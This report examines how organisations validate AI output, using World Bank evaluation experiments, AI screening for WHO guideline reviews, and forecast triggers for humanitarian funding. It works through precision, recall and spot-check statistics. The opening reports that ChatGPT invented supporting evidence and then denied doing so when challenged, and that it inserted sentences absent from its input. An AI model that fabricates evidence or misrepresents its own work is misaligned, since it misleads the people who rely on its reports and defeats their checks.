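The synthesis is the most worrying result for reviewers. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group found that its general messages were appropriate, but that ChatGPT had made up interventions and text to support them. An experienced evaluator would probably agree with the messages and so have less reason to check the examples. When staff challenged the inventions, ChatGPT's replies denied that it had made anything up, so asking a chatbot whether its evidence is genuine cannot replace checking the reports.

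The sentence-labelling scores in the table come from running GPT-4 through its programming interface. When staff used the ChatGPT website instead, it could handle only about 50 sentences at a time, and halfway through it started adding sentences that weren't in the material. A reviewer who checked only the first ten would have missed the problem. Comparing the input and output sentences would have exposed it without anyone having to judge the labels.

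IEG concluded that AI was very helpful for basic tasks. It recommended GPT-4 for simple classification if someone validated the output, and chatbots for explaining code. It advised against using GPT for more complex work, where false answers were more likely and harder to detect, and specifically against using chatbots to synthesise evidence from several sources.

Much of this advice is now dated. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group warned that the results could soon be obsolete, and current models are far more capable than GPT-4 was in 2023. But comparing a model's output with work that people have already done is still a good method, and an office can repeat it with any new model.

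### What the 2025 guidance note recommends

*Balancing Innovation and Rigor* (2025), a guidance note from the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group and IFAD, reports four later experiments. This time the models did well on summaries and syntheses as well as on classification. Completeness and relevance remained weaknesses when the models extracted information or synthesised texts, so evaluators still had reason to worry about omissions.

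For classification, the note recommends that evaluators label some documents by hand and calculate precision and recall. For summaries, which have no single correct answer, it recommends that they assess three qualities. *Balancing innovation and rigor*, the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's shorter account of the note, defines these as faithfulness (the facts agree with the source), relevance (the model selected the most important content) and coherence (the sentences are well written).

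A highly faithful summary can still be a bad one. For example, "The project installed 240 pumps, and 180 were working" is faithful to a report that also says the inspection took place a week after installation. Leaving out the timing makes the sentence nearly useless as evidence that pumps last.

IEG doesn't set the same performance threshold for every task. In one evaluation, it considered a recall of 0.75 and a precision of 0.60 potentially sufficient for a first literature search. If 400 relevant studies existed, a search that just met this standard would return 500 studies, 300 of them relevant. Evaluators could discard the other 200 as they read, but 100 relevant studies would still be missing.

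Missing 100 studies is tolerable if the evaluators also search in other ways and the missing studies resemble those they found, but much less so if most of the missing studies are in Portuguese. IEG requires higher scores for more consequential tasks, such as judging how far a group of projects met its targets.

The note also calls for testing the final wording of a prompt on documents that were not used to develop it. An evaluator who keeps rewording a prompt until the model gets 200 passages right may have written one that works only for those 200.

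### A validation with 200 passages

Suppose two evaluators in the water evaluation pick 200 passages at random from the project reports, label them by hand, and find that 40 concern repairs. Without access to their labels, the model selects 45 of the 200 passages, including 36 of the 40 that the evaluators identified.

The model therefore made nine false selections and missed four relevant passages. It correctly left out the other 151. The scores are:

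Precision = 36/45 = 80%

Recall = 36/40 = 90%

IEG's list of measures also includes the F1 score, which combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Here it is about 85%. A single number is convenient for comparing two models, but F1 gives false selections and omissions equal weight. Omissions matter more in this evaluation, because an evaluator can remove nine irrelevant passages in a few minutes, while the four missing ones might describe the only villages that paid for repairs without charging a fee.

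Accuracy, the share of all labels that are correct, is even less informative. The model labelled 187 of the 200 passages correctly, or 93.5%, but a program that rejected every passage would get 160 right, or 80%, without finding anything about repairs. The same caution applies to GPT-4's score of just over 76% in the disaster test. If only a fifth of the projects had concerned disasters, a program that always answered "no" would have scored 80%.

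The scores are also uncertain. The 90% recall is based on only 40 relevant passages, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 76% to 97%. The interval for precision is about 65% to 90%. An office that needs to be sure of 90% recall would have to label more passages, preferably including many more relevant ones.

Reading all 13 mistakes first can show evaluators patterns that they can't see from the percentages. For example, the four missed passages might all describe women's savings groups that paid a mechanic, without using the word "maintenance". The evaluators can then add this pattern to the instructions and test the model again on new passages.

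Human labels can be wrong too. If one evaluator counts "the committee has opened a bank account" as a passage about repairs and her colleague doesn't, the model will disagree with one of them whichever label it gives. They should label the passages separately and discuss the differences before they score the model. *Classifying and benchmarking LLM-extracted summaries for policy evaluation* (Dzebo and Kappe, 2026) reports that an AI tool extracted usable summaries from evaluation documents with about 85% agreement with human coding. Some of the disagreements may be the coders' errors or reasonable differences of opinion, so the remaining 15% should not be read as the tool's error rate.

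Still, such differences matter at this scale. Dzebo and Kappe worked with 81,758 summaries from 2,164 policy evaluations. If 15% of the summaries differed from what a human coder would have written, that would be more than 12,000, too many for a team to discuss one by one.

### What 100 clean checks prove

Evaluators often check a sample of finished output instead of labelling passages in advance. Suppose the model has extracted 1,500 figures from the water reports, and an evaluator compares 100 of them, chosen at random, with the originals. If she finds no errors, she can tell the board that errors are probably rare, but not that all the figures are correct.

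The spot-check calculation for ENISA's footnotes started from a known number of errors. Here the evaluator knows the result of the check and wants to know how many errors could remain. If a share *p* of all the figures is wrong, each figure she draws is right with a probability of 1 − *p*. The chance that all 100 are right is:

(1 − *p*)^100

If 1% of the figures are wrong, she has about a 37% chance of drawing a clean sample, so this would be no surprise at all. At 2% the chance is about 13%, and at 3% it falls just below 5%. To find the exact limit, she sets the formula equal to 0.05 and solves for *p*:

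*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.0295, or about 3%

If the error rate were above 3%, she would have had less than a one in 20 chance of seeing no errors. That is what 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 3% means. The true rate may well be zero, but more than 40 of the 1,500 figures could be wrong, and a sample with no errors would still not be especially unlikely.

When a check finds no errors, the limit is roughly three divided by the number of items checked. To bring the limit down to 1%, she would have to check about 300 figures and find no errors. If she found one error in her original 100, the limit would rise to about 4.7%.

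The calculation assumes that she recognises every error. If she notices only 70% of the errors she looks at, the 3% limit becomes about 4.2%. It also assumes that she chose the figures independently. If she took 20 figures from each of five reports to save time, she has learned only about those five, and the model may have misread a table in a sixth report that supplies 30 figures.

The limit also covers only false findings, so it doesn't apply to figures that the model overlooked.

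Whether a 3% error rate is acceptable depends on how the evaluation uses the figures. A few mistakes will hardly change an average of 1,500 figures. But if the report singles out one country because only 12% of its pumps work, someone should check every figure behind that claim, because the director from that country will check them too.

### When a validation stops being valid

An accuracy score applies to one model, with one set of instructions, on one kind of document. Changing the model alone can make a large difference. In the 2023 disaster test, GPT-4 was over 76% accurate, while the Bank's own tool was about 57% accurate on the same task. IEG also got slightly different results when it reran the same prompts on the same models.

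Organisations that work in many languages need to consider how well a model handles each of them. *AI in qualitative research*, from the International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI), reports a test in which several models sorted survey answers in people's native languages into job categories. The models matched human labels in 80% to 87% of cases, compared with 89.3% for the researchers' benchmark model. These results are encouraging, but they concern short answers about jobs, so they do not justify assuming that a model tested on English water reports will do as well on Swahili ones.

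Terms vary by region even within one language. In much of Latin America, a village water committee may be called a *junta de agua*, but *junta* can also mean a military government or a meeting. A model can probably define all three meanings. Evaluators still have to test whether it classifies a complaint about the *junta* as evidence about repairs, with help from a colleague who reads Spanish and knows how these committees work.

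Precision can fall sharply even if the model's recall and rate of false selections stay the same as in the test. In the sample of 200 passages, a fifth were relevant, and the model wrongly selected nine of the 160 irrelevant ones, or about 5.6%. If the evaluators used it at the same rates on 10,000 passages from school-building reports, of which only 200 concern pump repairs, it would find 180 of the relevant passages and wrongly select about 551 of the 9,800 irrelevant ones. Precision would fall from 80% to about 25% because a much larger share of the passages is irrelevant.

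Checking a new model version takes less work than checking a new language or region, because the evaluators can run the same 200 labelled passages through it and compare the results without labelling anything new. They should compare individual mistakes as well as scores, because two versions can both have 90% recall and miss different passages. If the office has published its labels, the new model may have been trained on them, so it is wise to keep some labelled passages private.

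A new language, region, type of report or question requires new human labels, including for passages that the model rejected. For example, if the board asks who repairs the pumps instead of who pays for them, the old labels no longer apply, even though the documents and the model are the same.

### Who can check the evaluators

The AI strategy of the World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group (IEG) puts quality before efficiency. IEG discloses which models it used, how it validated them and how accurate they were, generally in report appendices. This gives the Board much more detail than a general assurance of human oversight. For example, an executive director's adviser who reads that a model had 90% recall can ask whether the test included reports in French.

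*Quality first*, the strategy of the World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group (IEG), acknowledges that the analysts who use AI know far more about what happened than the team leaders and managers who check their work. For example, a manager can't tell from a polished synthesis that an analyst changed the instructions after the test. IEG's response is to involve other analysts, data scientists and evaluators in governing AI use, along with an AI Review Board. It also avoids some uses altogether, such as analysing interviews with vulnerable people.

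Peer reviewers are more likely than managers to ask difficult technical questions, but they have their own deadlines and may be reluctant to delay a report over four missed passages. The World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group (IEG) could make their review easier by requiring the analyst to show them the mistakes found in the validation, which they could read in half an hour.

The World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group (IEG, 2026) plans to use AI in validation, its check on project staff's own reports, as well as in evaluations. This needs particular care if project staff also use AI. A project team might summarise its files with a language model, and the summary might leave out an engineer's warning that the pumps need parts nobody sells locally. If IEG's evaluator then summarises the same files with a similar model, that summary may omit the warning too. The two summaries would agree,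 and the Board would take that agreement as independent confirmation that the project had gone well.

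## Evidence reviews behind World Health Organization guidelines

The World Bank's evaluators were willing to accept a first literature search that found three quarters of the relevant studies. Health guidelines need a more complete search, because a missed study may be the one that shows a treatment is dangerous. The World Health Organization (WHO) has several groups of people examine the research before it gives advice, but if AI does the searching, most of these groups will see only the studies the AI kept.

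### From a question to a recommendation

The *Handbook for Guideline Development* (WHO, 2014) sets out how WHO develops its guidelines. Suppose a health ministry asks whether clinics should give pregnant women a new malaria tablet instead of the old one. WHO staff form a steering group, which brings in outside experts as a guideline development group. Together they turn the request into a question with four parts: the patients, the treatment, the alternative, and the outcomes that matter, such as malaria and miscarriage. The Guideline Review Committee, about 30 people from WHO's regions and outside the organisation, must then approve the plan for the guideline.

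A team then carries out a systematic review, looking for all the research on the question using methods fixed in advance. The team searches databases and reads the titles and abstracts (the short summaries at the top of papers). It discards clearly irrelevant papers and reads the rest in full. From the studies that qualify, it extracts data such as the number of miscarriages in each group, and it judges how far each study's design could have biased the result. If the studies are similar enough, the team combines their results statistically in a meta-analysis. Under the handbook, at least two people should select studies and extract data independently.

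The team then uses a method called GRADE to rate the certainty of the evidence for each outcome. The expert group weighs the benefits, harms, costs and patients' preferences, and agrees on a recommendation. Outside reviewers comment on the draft, and the Guideline Review Committee examines the finished document. A standard guideline usually takes 9 to 24 months.

### What the later stages can catch

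Suppose AI screened the abstracts for the malaria review and made two mistakes. It selected a trial that included only men, and it rejected a small Portuguese-language trial from Mozambique in which more women miscarried on the new tablet.

The review team will discard the trial in men as soon as someone reads it in full, but it will find the Mozambican trial only if someone looks through the rejected abstracts. WHO asks teams to report their reasons for excluding papers they have read in full, but only a total for abstracts rejected earlier. The Mozambican trial would therefore appear only as one of several thousand "records excluded".

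GRADE could even hide the problem. Assessors lower their rating when studies contradict each other, so if the missing trial was the only one to contradict the rest, the evidence will look more consistent without it and may get a higher rating. Assessors also look for signs that unfavourable studies are missing, but these are hard to see when there are few trials. WHO wants the same team to do the review and the GRADE assessment. This makes sense because the team knows the studies, but it means the rating isn't an independent check on the search.

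The experts have a better chance of noticing that a study is missing. A malaria specialist from Maputo may ask why a trial she read about two years ago was left out, and an outside reviewer could do the same later. WHO expects its expert panels to represent all the regions concerned, which makes the advice fairer and helps panels notice missing studies, although experts can only ask about studies they know.

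The Guideline Review Committee is unlikely to notice if a trial is missing from the evidence review, because it checks how a guideline was developed and leaves the technical content to others. Its first review, before screening begins, is a good opportunity to ask how the guideline team will test an AI tool. If the committee waits until the guideline is finished, the team may have to repeat months of work.

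### WHO's own rules on AI

WHO appears to have no published rules on using AI to develop guidelines. Its handbook dates from 2014, well before current language models. In June 2026, WHO still listed that edition on its website. The additional chapters listed with it covered subjects such as qualitative research and diagnostic tests, but not AI. WHO keeps some guidance for guideline developers on its intranet, so an internal rule may exist.

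The old handbook still limits how a team can use AI. Under it, "two people" should select studies independently, so replacing one of them with a language model would, on a plain reading, depart from the handbook, but adding one as a third reader would not. When WHO commissions an outside review, the steering group has to approve the protocol before the search starts and could ask about AI then.

WHO's *Artificial intelligence and evidence-informed policy* (2026) is a discussion paper for policymakers, regulators, health managers and AI developers that offers considerations instead of binding rules. It recommends treating AI findings as provisional and leaving people to frame the questions, judge the quality of the evidence and weigh the ethics. For reviews that are continually updated, it recommends combining automated searches with "structured human verification". A team could follow this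 sensible advice but still check only the studies the AI selected, without checking any it rejected.

### Who answers for the tool

The most detailed expectations come from the organisations that publish systematic reviews. In October 2025, Cochrane, which specialises in health, issued a joint position with three similar bodies, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence. In that position, Flemyng and colleagues (2025) support the Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE) recommendations, which several of them helped to write.

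Review teams are responsible for the content of their reviews and for any use of AI in them. They have to justify using a tool by showing that it is methodologically sound, won't make the conclusions less reliable, and suits the particular review.

In their joint position, Flemyng and colleagues divide validation between developers and review authors. They expect developers to publish their tests and the tool's known limitations. They expect review authors to read those tests critically, look for independent evaluations, and run a pilot on their own material if they are still unsure. They acknowledge that a pilot takes time and skill, so a small team may decide that the tool isn't worth the effort.

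Authors must report any AI that makes or suggests a judgement, such as which studies qualify, what data they contain or how strong the evidence is. They should name the tool, its version and the date, explain what it did and how they validated it, and declare any interest they have in it. They generally don't need to report AI that corrected their spelling. Without this exemption, there could be so many routine declarations that disclosure would be useless to an EU funding agency.

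Farhad Shokraneh, a specialist in systematic reviews, said in The New Republic's *How AI Is Reshaping Science's Most Trusted Tool* that the guidance tells people what to do "without telling them how to do it". That is a fair complaint about the joint position, which sets no minimum recall. But a single minimum would be hard to defend, because missing some studies is more acceptable in a quick overview than in advice on a drug for pregnant women. The four bodies are working on a framework to help authors decide what level of recall is acceptable.

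Gerald Gartlehner of Cochrane Austria has presented one way to set a limit based on what users expect of a tool. Reviewers would abandon a tool if its measured performance fell below a "futility boundary", or if even the optimistic end of its confidence interval fell short of a higher bar, set above what 75% of users expect. A small trial gives a wide interval, so a mediocre tool could pass the second test until a larger trial narrowed the interval.

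It is unclear how far RAISE binds a team working for WHO. WHO's handbook requires reviews to meet the standards in Cochrane's handbook, but the joint position is a separate document, addressed to authors who publish with the four bodies. WHO could remove the doubt by including the reporting list in its contracts.

Other bodies that summarise research for governments could use the same list. It is unclear what the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research, or the UN's scientific panel on AI requires of its authors when they use AI.

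### AI and human screeners compared

People also miss studies. Flemyng and colleagues cite an estimate that a single person screening abstracts has a 13% risk of wrongly excluding a relevant study. An AI tool can therefore be useful even if it makes some mistakes.

*Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, a 2025 preprint by Christian Cao and colleagues, compared a system called otto-SR with graduate-level researchers. According to UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*, the system used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to screen studies and o3-mini to extract data, both since overtaken by newer models. In a screening test of 32,357 records from five published reviews, otto-SR found 96.7% of the relevant studies, while the researchers found 81.7%. Both rejected about 98% of the irrelevant ones.

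To make those percentages easier to compare, the table below applies them to 5,000 abstracts, of which 100 are relevant. The first row shows a hypothetical tool with 95% recall that wrongly selects 10% of the irrelevant abstracts. The other two rows use the rates from the preprint.

| Screener | Relevant studies missed | Irrelevant abstracts selected |
|---|---|---|
| Invented tool | 5 | 490 |
| otto-SR | About 3 | About 103 |
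| Researchers in the otto-SR study | About 18 | About 93 |

The preprint also describes a more demanding test, in which otto-SR repeated and updated 12 Cochrane reviews, starting from 146,276 records. Two people checked every discrepancy. In at least half of the reviews, the system wrongly excluded no studies. It found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the originals, though some of the extra 50 may have appeared after the original searches. After the human checks, the new data gave two reviews statistically significant results they had previously lacked and removed significance in a third.

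Price (2025), in *AI Slashes Time to Produce Gold-Standard Medical Reviews*, relays a *Nature* report that the 12 reviews took two days, under a headline that added "But Sceptics Urge Caution". One reason for caution is lack of access. A librarian writing on the UBC Wiki in July 2025 had talked to otto-SR's developers but could not assess the tool because they had not released it, and the page still described it as unreleased in 2026. A WHO review team therefore couldn't run it on its own malaria abstracts, which is the test that matters most to that team.

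The screening scores also depend on the original reviews' final choices, which the researchers treated as the correct answers. If the original authors had overlooked a trial, otto-SR would have lost points for finding it. The published reviews may have been in the models' training data, which would make the test easier for them than a new question. The human screeners missed more than the 13% of relevant studies that a single reader is estimated to miss, so a more experienced team might have narrowed the gap, although the two figures come from different reviews and aren't directly comparable.

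Other results are less favourable to AI. *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses* finds that language models screening abstracts have a recall of 86.6%, which means they miss about 13 of every 100 relevant studies. People have about the same recall but are better at rejecting irrelevant papers. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews* reports high recall for two models, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but still recommends them as support for people who supervise the work.

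The evidence justifies using AI as one of the screeners, at least after a pilot, but a WHO team can't assume it will reach 97% recall on a review question where nobody has tested it.

### Errors in the extracted data

Otto-SR also extracted data more accurately than human researchers. In the preprint, its answers on 4,495 data points from 495 studies were compared with a reference set by people who did not know where each answer came from. The system was right 93.1% of the time and the human researchers 79.7%. At those rates, 1,000 figures extracted for a guideline would contain about 69 errors if the AI extracted them, or about 203 if people did, before any checking.

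Some errors would matter far more than others. Suppose a malaria trial recorded 24 miscarriages among 400 women on the new tablet and 12 among 400 on the old one. If the AI swaps the two groups, a tablet that doubled the risk appears to halve it. Both numbers are in the paper, so a reviewer who only searches for "24" will miss the swap unless she also checks the column heading.

The choice of measure can also hide omissions. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models* (2026) compares AI with people who spent about a year extracting data from 536 papers on COVID-19 models. It uses two measures of how similar two lists are. If A is the human list and B is the AI list, these are:

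Jaccard index = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Overlap coefficient = |A ∩ B| / min(|A|, |B|)

The Jaccard index divides the number of shared items by the number of distinct items across the two lists, while the overlap coefficient divides it by the length of the shorter list. Suppose a reviewer lists four side effects, nausea, vomiting, dizziness and miscarriage, and the AI lists only the first three. The Jaccard index is 3/4, or 75%, but the overlap coefficient is 3/3, or 100%, even though the AI left out miscarriage, the most important item. A high overlap coefficient therefore doesn't show that an extraction is complete, so it helps that the study reports both measures.

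*AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model* describes a test much closer to ordinary practice. In six ongoing reviews, versions of Claude extracted the data and a person verified them. Other staff extracted data in the traditional way, and adjudicators compared the two without knowing which was which. A WHO contractor could copy this design on a small scale before relying on AI. The contractor would still have to decide whether verification is enough, because WHO's handbook expects independent extraction and a person who has already seen the AI's figure isn't working independently.

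### Five missing studies among 4,415

A common way to check an AI screener is to read a random sample of the abstracts it rejected. This worked reasonably well for the filtered consultation replies, where the tool had missed hundreds, but it works badly when the tool has missed only a few studies.

The hypothetical tool in the table selects 585 abstracts, of which 95 are relevant. It rejects the other 4,415, of which five are relevant. About 99.9% of its rejections are therefore correct, but it misses one in 20 of the relevant studies.

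If a reviewer reads 500 of the rejected abstracts at random, the average number of missed studies she will find is:

500 × 5/4,415 ≈ 0.57

She has about a 55% chance of finding none of the five, and the check will take her just over four hours at 30 seconds an abstract. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, she would need to read about 2,000 abstracts.

If the reviewer finds no relevant studies in a sample of 500 rejected records, the rejected pile could still plausibly contain about 25. The tool would then have found 95 of 120 relevant studies, a recall of about 79%. A sample of this size can therefore reveal a very poor tool, but it can't distinguish a good one from a fairly poor one.

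### Better ways to find them

The reviewer could sensibly spend the same four hours on the abstracts that the tool came closest to selecting. Suppose the team loosens the tool's instructions so that it wrongly selects 20% of the irrelevant abstracts instead of 10%, and its recall rises from 95% to 99%. People then have 494 more abstracts to read, and four of them are relevant. The random sample of 500 would have found about 0.6 relevant abstracts on average. The team would have to test the assumed improvement in recall.

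*Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) describes a model trained on decisions from one review. The paper supports erring towards inclusion during screening, because people can remove wrongly selected studies when they read them in full.

That paper also distinguishes two ways of dividing the work. AI can screen first and a person can review its choices, or people can screen first with AI as the second reader. With AI as second reader, a person screens all 5,000 abstracts, which takes about 42 hours, and someone settles the disagreements. If the person misses 13% of the relevant studies, the AI misses 5% and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 0.65% of the relevant studies. Their mistakes are probably related, since a vague abstract can mislead both, but they would still jointly miss at most 5%. Using AI as second reader saves only the second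 person's time, but the trade-off seems worthwhile for a drug in pregnancy.

Vivekanantha, Son and colleagues (2026) tested a more cautious version in *Using a large language model as a third reviewer*, where GPT-5 screened full papers alongside two people. A WHO team could use this arrangement now and still meet the two-person standard.

A team that can't read everything could follow the workflow in *Using full agreement across multiple large language models for title-and-abstract screening*. Several people first screen 10% to 20% of the abstracts and agree on the answers. They test three models against those answers and stop if the results are poor. Otherwise, the team accepts the models' answer wherever all three agree, and a person decides the rest.

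The early stop is useful because the team learns that a tool is bad before depending on it. But the test, a 20% sample of the 5,000 abstracts, would include only about 20 relevant studies. Even if the models found every one, their true recall could plausibly be as low as 86%. The three models can also make the same mistake. If the Mozambican abstract never mentions pregnancy, all three may reject it, and no person will see it.

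The remaining methods don't depend on the AI's judgement. Before screening begins, the team can ask the expert group to name the relevant trials it already knows, then check where the tool put them. This takes perhaps an hour, but well-known trials tend to be the easy ones to screen. In its handbook, WHO also tells teams to go through the reference lists of existing guidelines and good reviews, consider unpublished research and trial registers, and search in WHO's six official languages if resources allow. Portuguese isn't one of the six, so the trial from Mozambique might never have been among the 5,000 abstracts, in which case checking the AI's rejections would not have found it.

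### When there is no time

Without AI, evidence reviewed in a health emergency may get much less scrutiny than two careful reviewers would give it. WHO sometimes has to issue advice within hours or days, and it accepts in its handbook that a full systematic review may then be impossible. In rapid reviews, one person often screens all the abstracts, so Flemyng and colleagues see a role for AI as the second reader.

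AI may be less suitable for the later judgements. Guyatt (2026), who helped develop GRADE, is optimistic about AI's potential, but in *GRADE Meets AI* he considers none of the tools for reviewing and grading evidence user-friendly, trustworthy or affordable enough for widespread use. An emergency panel could reasonably use AI to help find the trials and still have its own members rate the evidence.

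Even in an emergency, WHO expects a guideline to identify its sources and document how the panel reached its decision. For the malaria tablet, the panel could add that AI screened 5,000 abstracts, that one person read the 585 it selected and about 500 borderline rejections, and that nobody read the rest. WHO's rapid advice guidelines also carry a date by which staff must review them. If nobody has read the remaining abstracts by then, the review could start with them.

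## Forecasts that release humanitarian funds

WHO's experts still discuss the evidence in an emergency, even if they have only hours. Humanitarian agencies sometimes decide months earlier, by choosing a forecast to watch and agreeing on a threshold, a plan and a sum of money. When the forecast crosses the threshold, they release the money with little further debate.

Agencies call this anticipatory action. OCHA, the UN's humanitarian coordination office, defines it in its *Guidance* (2025) on floods as acting ahead of a predicted hazard to prevent or reduce its effects, and adds that it works best with thresholds or decision rules agreed beforehand. OCHA also manages the Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF). The UN's most senior official in a country asks the Emergency Relief Coordinator, who heads OCHA, to set up a framework. Once all its parts are agreed, the Coordinator endorses it,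 initially for two years. Once it is endorsed, according to CERF, reaching the trigger starts an automated allocation to projects CERF has already approved.

People therefore apply their judgement when designing the rule rather than when reviewing each forecast. This can still satisfy the UN principle that life-and-death decisions require human intervention, but only if the people who approved the rule understood when it would release funds and how often it would be wrong.

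### Bangladesh, July 2020

In a severe monsoon, floods along Bangladesh's Jamuna river destroy homes and drown livestock. The pilot plan for 2020, *Anticipatory Humanitarian Action* (2020), covered five districts. The UN's Resident Coordinator in Bangladesh endorsed it on 25 June, and the Emergency Relief Coordinator approved it the next day. The Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF) set aside $5.34 million for three UN agencies, mostly for cash payments. About 61,500 households would each get 4,500 taka (roughly $53) before the flood.

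The plan had two thresholds, both measured at the Bahadurabad gauging station:

- **Readiness:** the Global Flood Awareness System (GloFAS) predicts, ten days ahead, a more than 50% chance that the flow will exceed 100,000 cubic metres per second over three days.
- **Activation:** the Bangladeshi government's five-day forecast shows the water rising more than 0.85 metres above the official danger level.

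GloFAS feeds weather forecasts into a model of how rain becomes river flow, and the government's model calculates how water moves down the river. Neither forecast comes from AI, but a rule for releasing money works the same way whatever kind of model produces the forecast.

*Flood 2020, Trigger Analysis Bangladesh* (Hassan, 2021) explains how the designers chose the 0.85-metre threshold. Villagers said they had to leave when water covered the floors of their houses, at about one metre above the danger level. The government's forecast was typically off by 15 to 30 centimetres, so the designers lowered the threshold by 15 centimetres, accepting more false alarms in order to miss fewer floods.

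A team led by the Bangladesh Red Crescent Society logged the forecasts twice a day and told the agencies by email and WhatsApp when one crossed a threshold. CERF then sent approval letters it had prepared in advance. The Resident Coordinator could call a meeting to coordinate the work, but CERF could release the money without waiting for it.

The team declared the readiness threshold reached at 4 pm on Saturday 4 July. GloFAS predicted a severe flood in mid-July, but the government's five-day forecast that day showed water levels falling. A committee could reasonably have waited for the two forecasts to agree. Under the rule, CERF launched its fastest allocation ever within four hours and released $5.2 million, according to OCHA's Centre for Humanitarian Data.

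On 11 July the government's model predicted that the river would cross the activation threshold on the 15th, and aid workers began distributing help. The river crossed it on the 14th, so the five-day forecast gave them three days' notice. Hassan reports that more than 220,000 people received assistance before the water reached life-threatening levels.

### What the evaluation found

In a survey afterwards, about 81% of recipients said the floods had severely affected them and another 18% said they were slightly affected, so the money had mostly gone to people in the flood's path. The survey doesn't show whether $53 does more good before a flood than after it. That would require comparing the recipients with similar families who were paid later.

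The forecast was less reliable about where the damage would be. The trigger team predicted which unions, the smallest units of local government, would suffer serious losses. Hassan compared its list with one derived from the government's flood map for 15 July:

| District | Unions forecast on 11 July | Unions on the 15 July map |
|---|---|---|
| Bogra | 13 | 8 |
| Gaibandha | 15 | 11 |
| Jamalpur | 55 | 39 |
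| Kurigram | 24 | 41 |
| Sirajganj | 26 | 30 |
| Total | 133 | 129 |

The totals almost match, but at least 21 unions on the later map, most of them in Kurigram, were not on the forecast list. An agency that checked only the totals would have missed the difference. Hassan cautions that it is difficult to tell which source was more accurate without a field survey.

The rule was also less clear than it looked. On 29 June, three days after the plan's approval, the river rose above the activation level for 39 hours. Hassan explains that this flood didn't qualify because the forecast had to show the water staying up for 72 hours, but the activation threshold written in the plan has no minimum duration. On 11 July the team consulted other forecasts to see whether the second flood would last long enough, the kind of case-by-case judgement the rule was supposed to replace.

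Even a clear threshold can become outdated. The designers wanted to act only in exceptional years, and treated one metre above the danger level as a once-in-ten-years flood. Yet the river crossed the slightly lower activation level in four of the five years from 2016 to 2020. Using only the data since 1991, Hassan puts the once-in-ten-years level 20 centimetres higher. The cause may be a change in the climate or the riverbed, but either way someone has to decide whether to raise the threshold and help fewer people, or keep it and find more money.

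The readiness threshold had a poor record too. In a reconstruction going back to 1987, GloFAS forecasts would have reached the threshold five times, but the river reached the activation level on only two of those occasions. The river also reached that level three times without a GloFAS warning, so precision and recall were both 40%. This was tolerable because the first stage paid only for preparations, and the second stage could start without the first.

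### Choosing which mistake to make

A simpler, invented example shows what the designers of a trigger have to decide. A district has four severe floods over 20 monsoon seasons. The trigger fires when a model gives at least a 50% chance of a severe flood. This happens five times, and three of those warnings are correct.

Recall = 3/4 = 75%

Precision = 3/5 = 60%

The trigger misses one flood in four, and two of its five releases are false alarms. The designers can't make both errors rarer just by moving the threshold. If they lower it, the trigger fires in every season when it fired before, plus some new ones:

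| Threshold | Releases | Floods caught | Floods missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 50% | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 30% | 9 | 4 | 0 | 5 |

The best threshold depends on how much each kind of mistake costs. Suppose an early release prevents $12 million of harm in a real flood and a false alarm wastes $5 million. Over the 20 seasons, mistakes would then cost least at the 50% threshold, where one missed flood and two false alarms total $22 million. Two missed floods at the 70% threshold would cost $24 million, and five false alarms at 30% would cost $25 million.

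But a family that receives $53 in a dry July can still buy food or repair its roof. If that benefit reduces the waste from a false alarm to $2 million, the three totals become $24 million, $16 million and $10 million, and the lowest threshold is clearly best. But nobody gets much use from free evacuation buses when no flood comes, and people may ignore the next warning. The fund may also run out of money, because nine releases cost almost twice as much as five. A false alarm in July can leave nothing for a real flood in August.

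A forecaster can supply the number of hits and misses but has no special authority to decide how many wasted releases are acceptable for each village helped in time. The people who sign the framework should make that decision, and they should see a table like this one before signing.

They should also see how little evidence it contains. Only four floods occurred in twenty seasons, and catching three of them is compatible with a true recall of anywhere between about 19% and 99%.

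### A machine-learned trigger in the Philippines

In a recent case in the Philippines, machine learning helped to release money. A data team at the Netherlands Red Cross, called 510, built a model that predicts how many houses a typhoon will destroy. According to the Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Peer review of 510's typhoon model and its use in the Philippines*, the model applies machine learning to typhoon track forecasts from a European weather centre, using records of past storms and the housing damage they caused.

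Under OCHA's *Anticipatory Action Framework Philippines* (2025), agencies compare the model's prediction with a separate threshold for each of three regions, at least 72 hours before a storm is due to reach land. The framework also sets a readiness threshold for wind speed.

On 5 November 2025 the national weather bureau forecast that Super Typhoon Fung-wong would arrive on the 10th with winds of 185 km/h, above the readiness threshold of 177 km/h. The next day the model's prediction passed the activation threshold, according to the World Food Programme (WFP)'s *Anticipatory Action to mitigate the impacts of Super Typhoon Uwan* (2025), which uses the storm's local name. WFP started sending $73 to each family's bank account that same day and reached 210,000 people with $3.1 million from Germany.

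CERF also released nearly $6 million on 6 November, but apparently not because of the model. An OCHA update in ReliefWeb's *Typhoon Fung-Wong* (2025) attributes that release to a forecast wind speed of 195 km/h, above a separate "observational" threshold of 185 km/h. An OCHA official said in an interview published by the United Nations that the money went out within two minutes of the activation being confirmed.

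Those two minutes don't include the work before confirmation. For the observational trigger, the framework calls for a meeting at which the agencies seek consensus on the available information and consider whether damaging winds will cover at least half of a region. So in the same storm, WFP acted on a machine-learned damage estimate, while CERF's larger sum depended on a weather forecast and a discussion.

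The observational trigger makes up for a weakness in the model. UNDRR's *Impact-based forecasting for anticipatory action to typhoons in the Philippines* explains that the model can't be better than the forecasts it receives, and that 72 hours ahead it can't identify a typhoon that will later intensify rapidly. OCHA added observational triggers to the activation process after reviewing the 2024 season, when six cyclones hit the country in five weeks.

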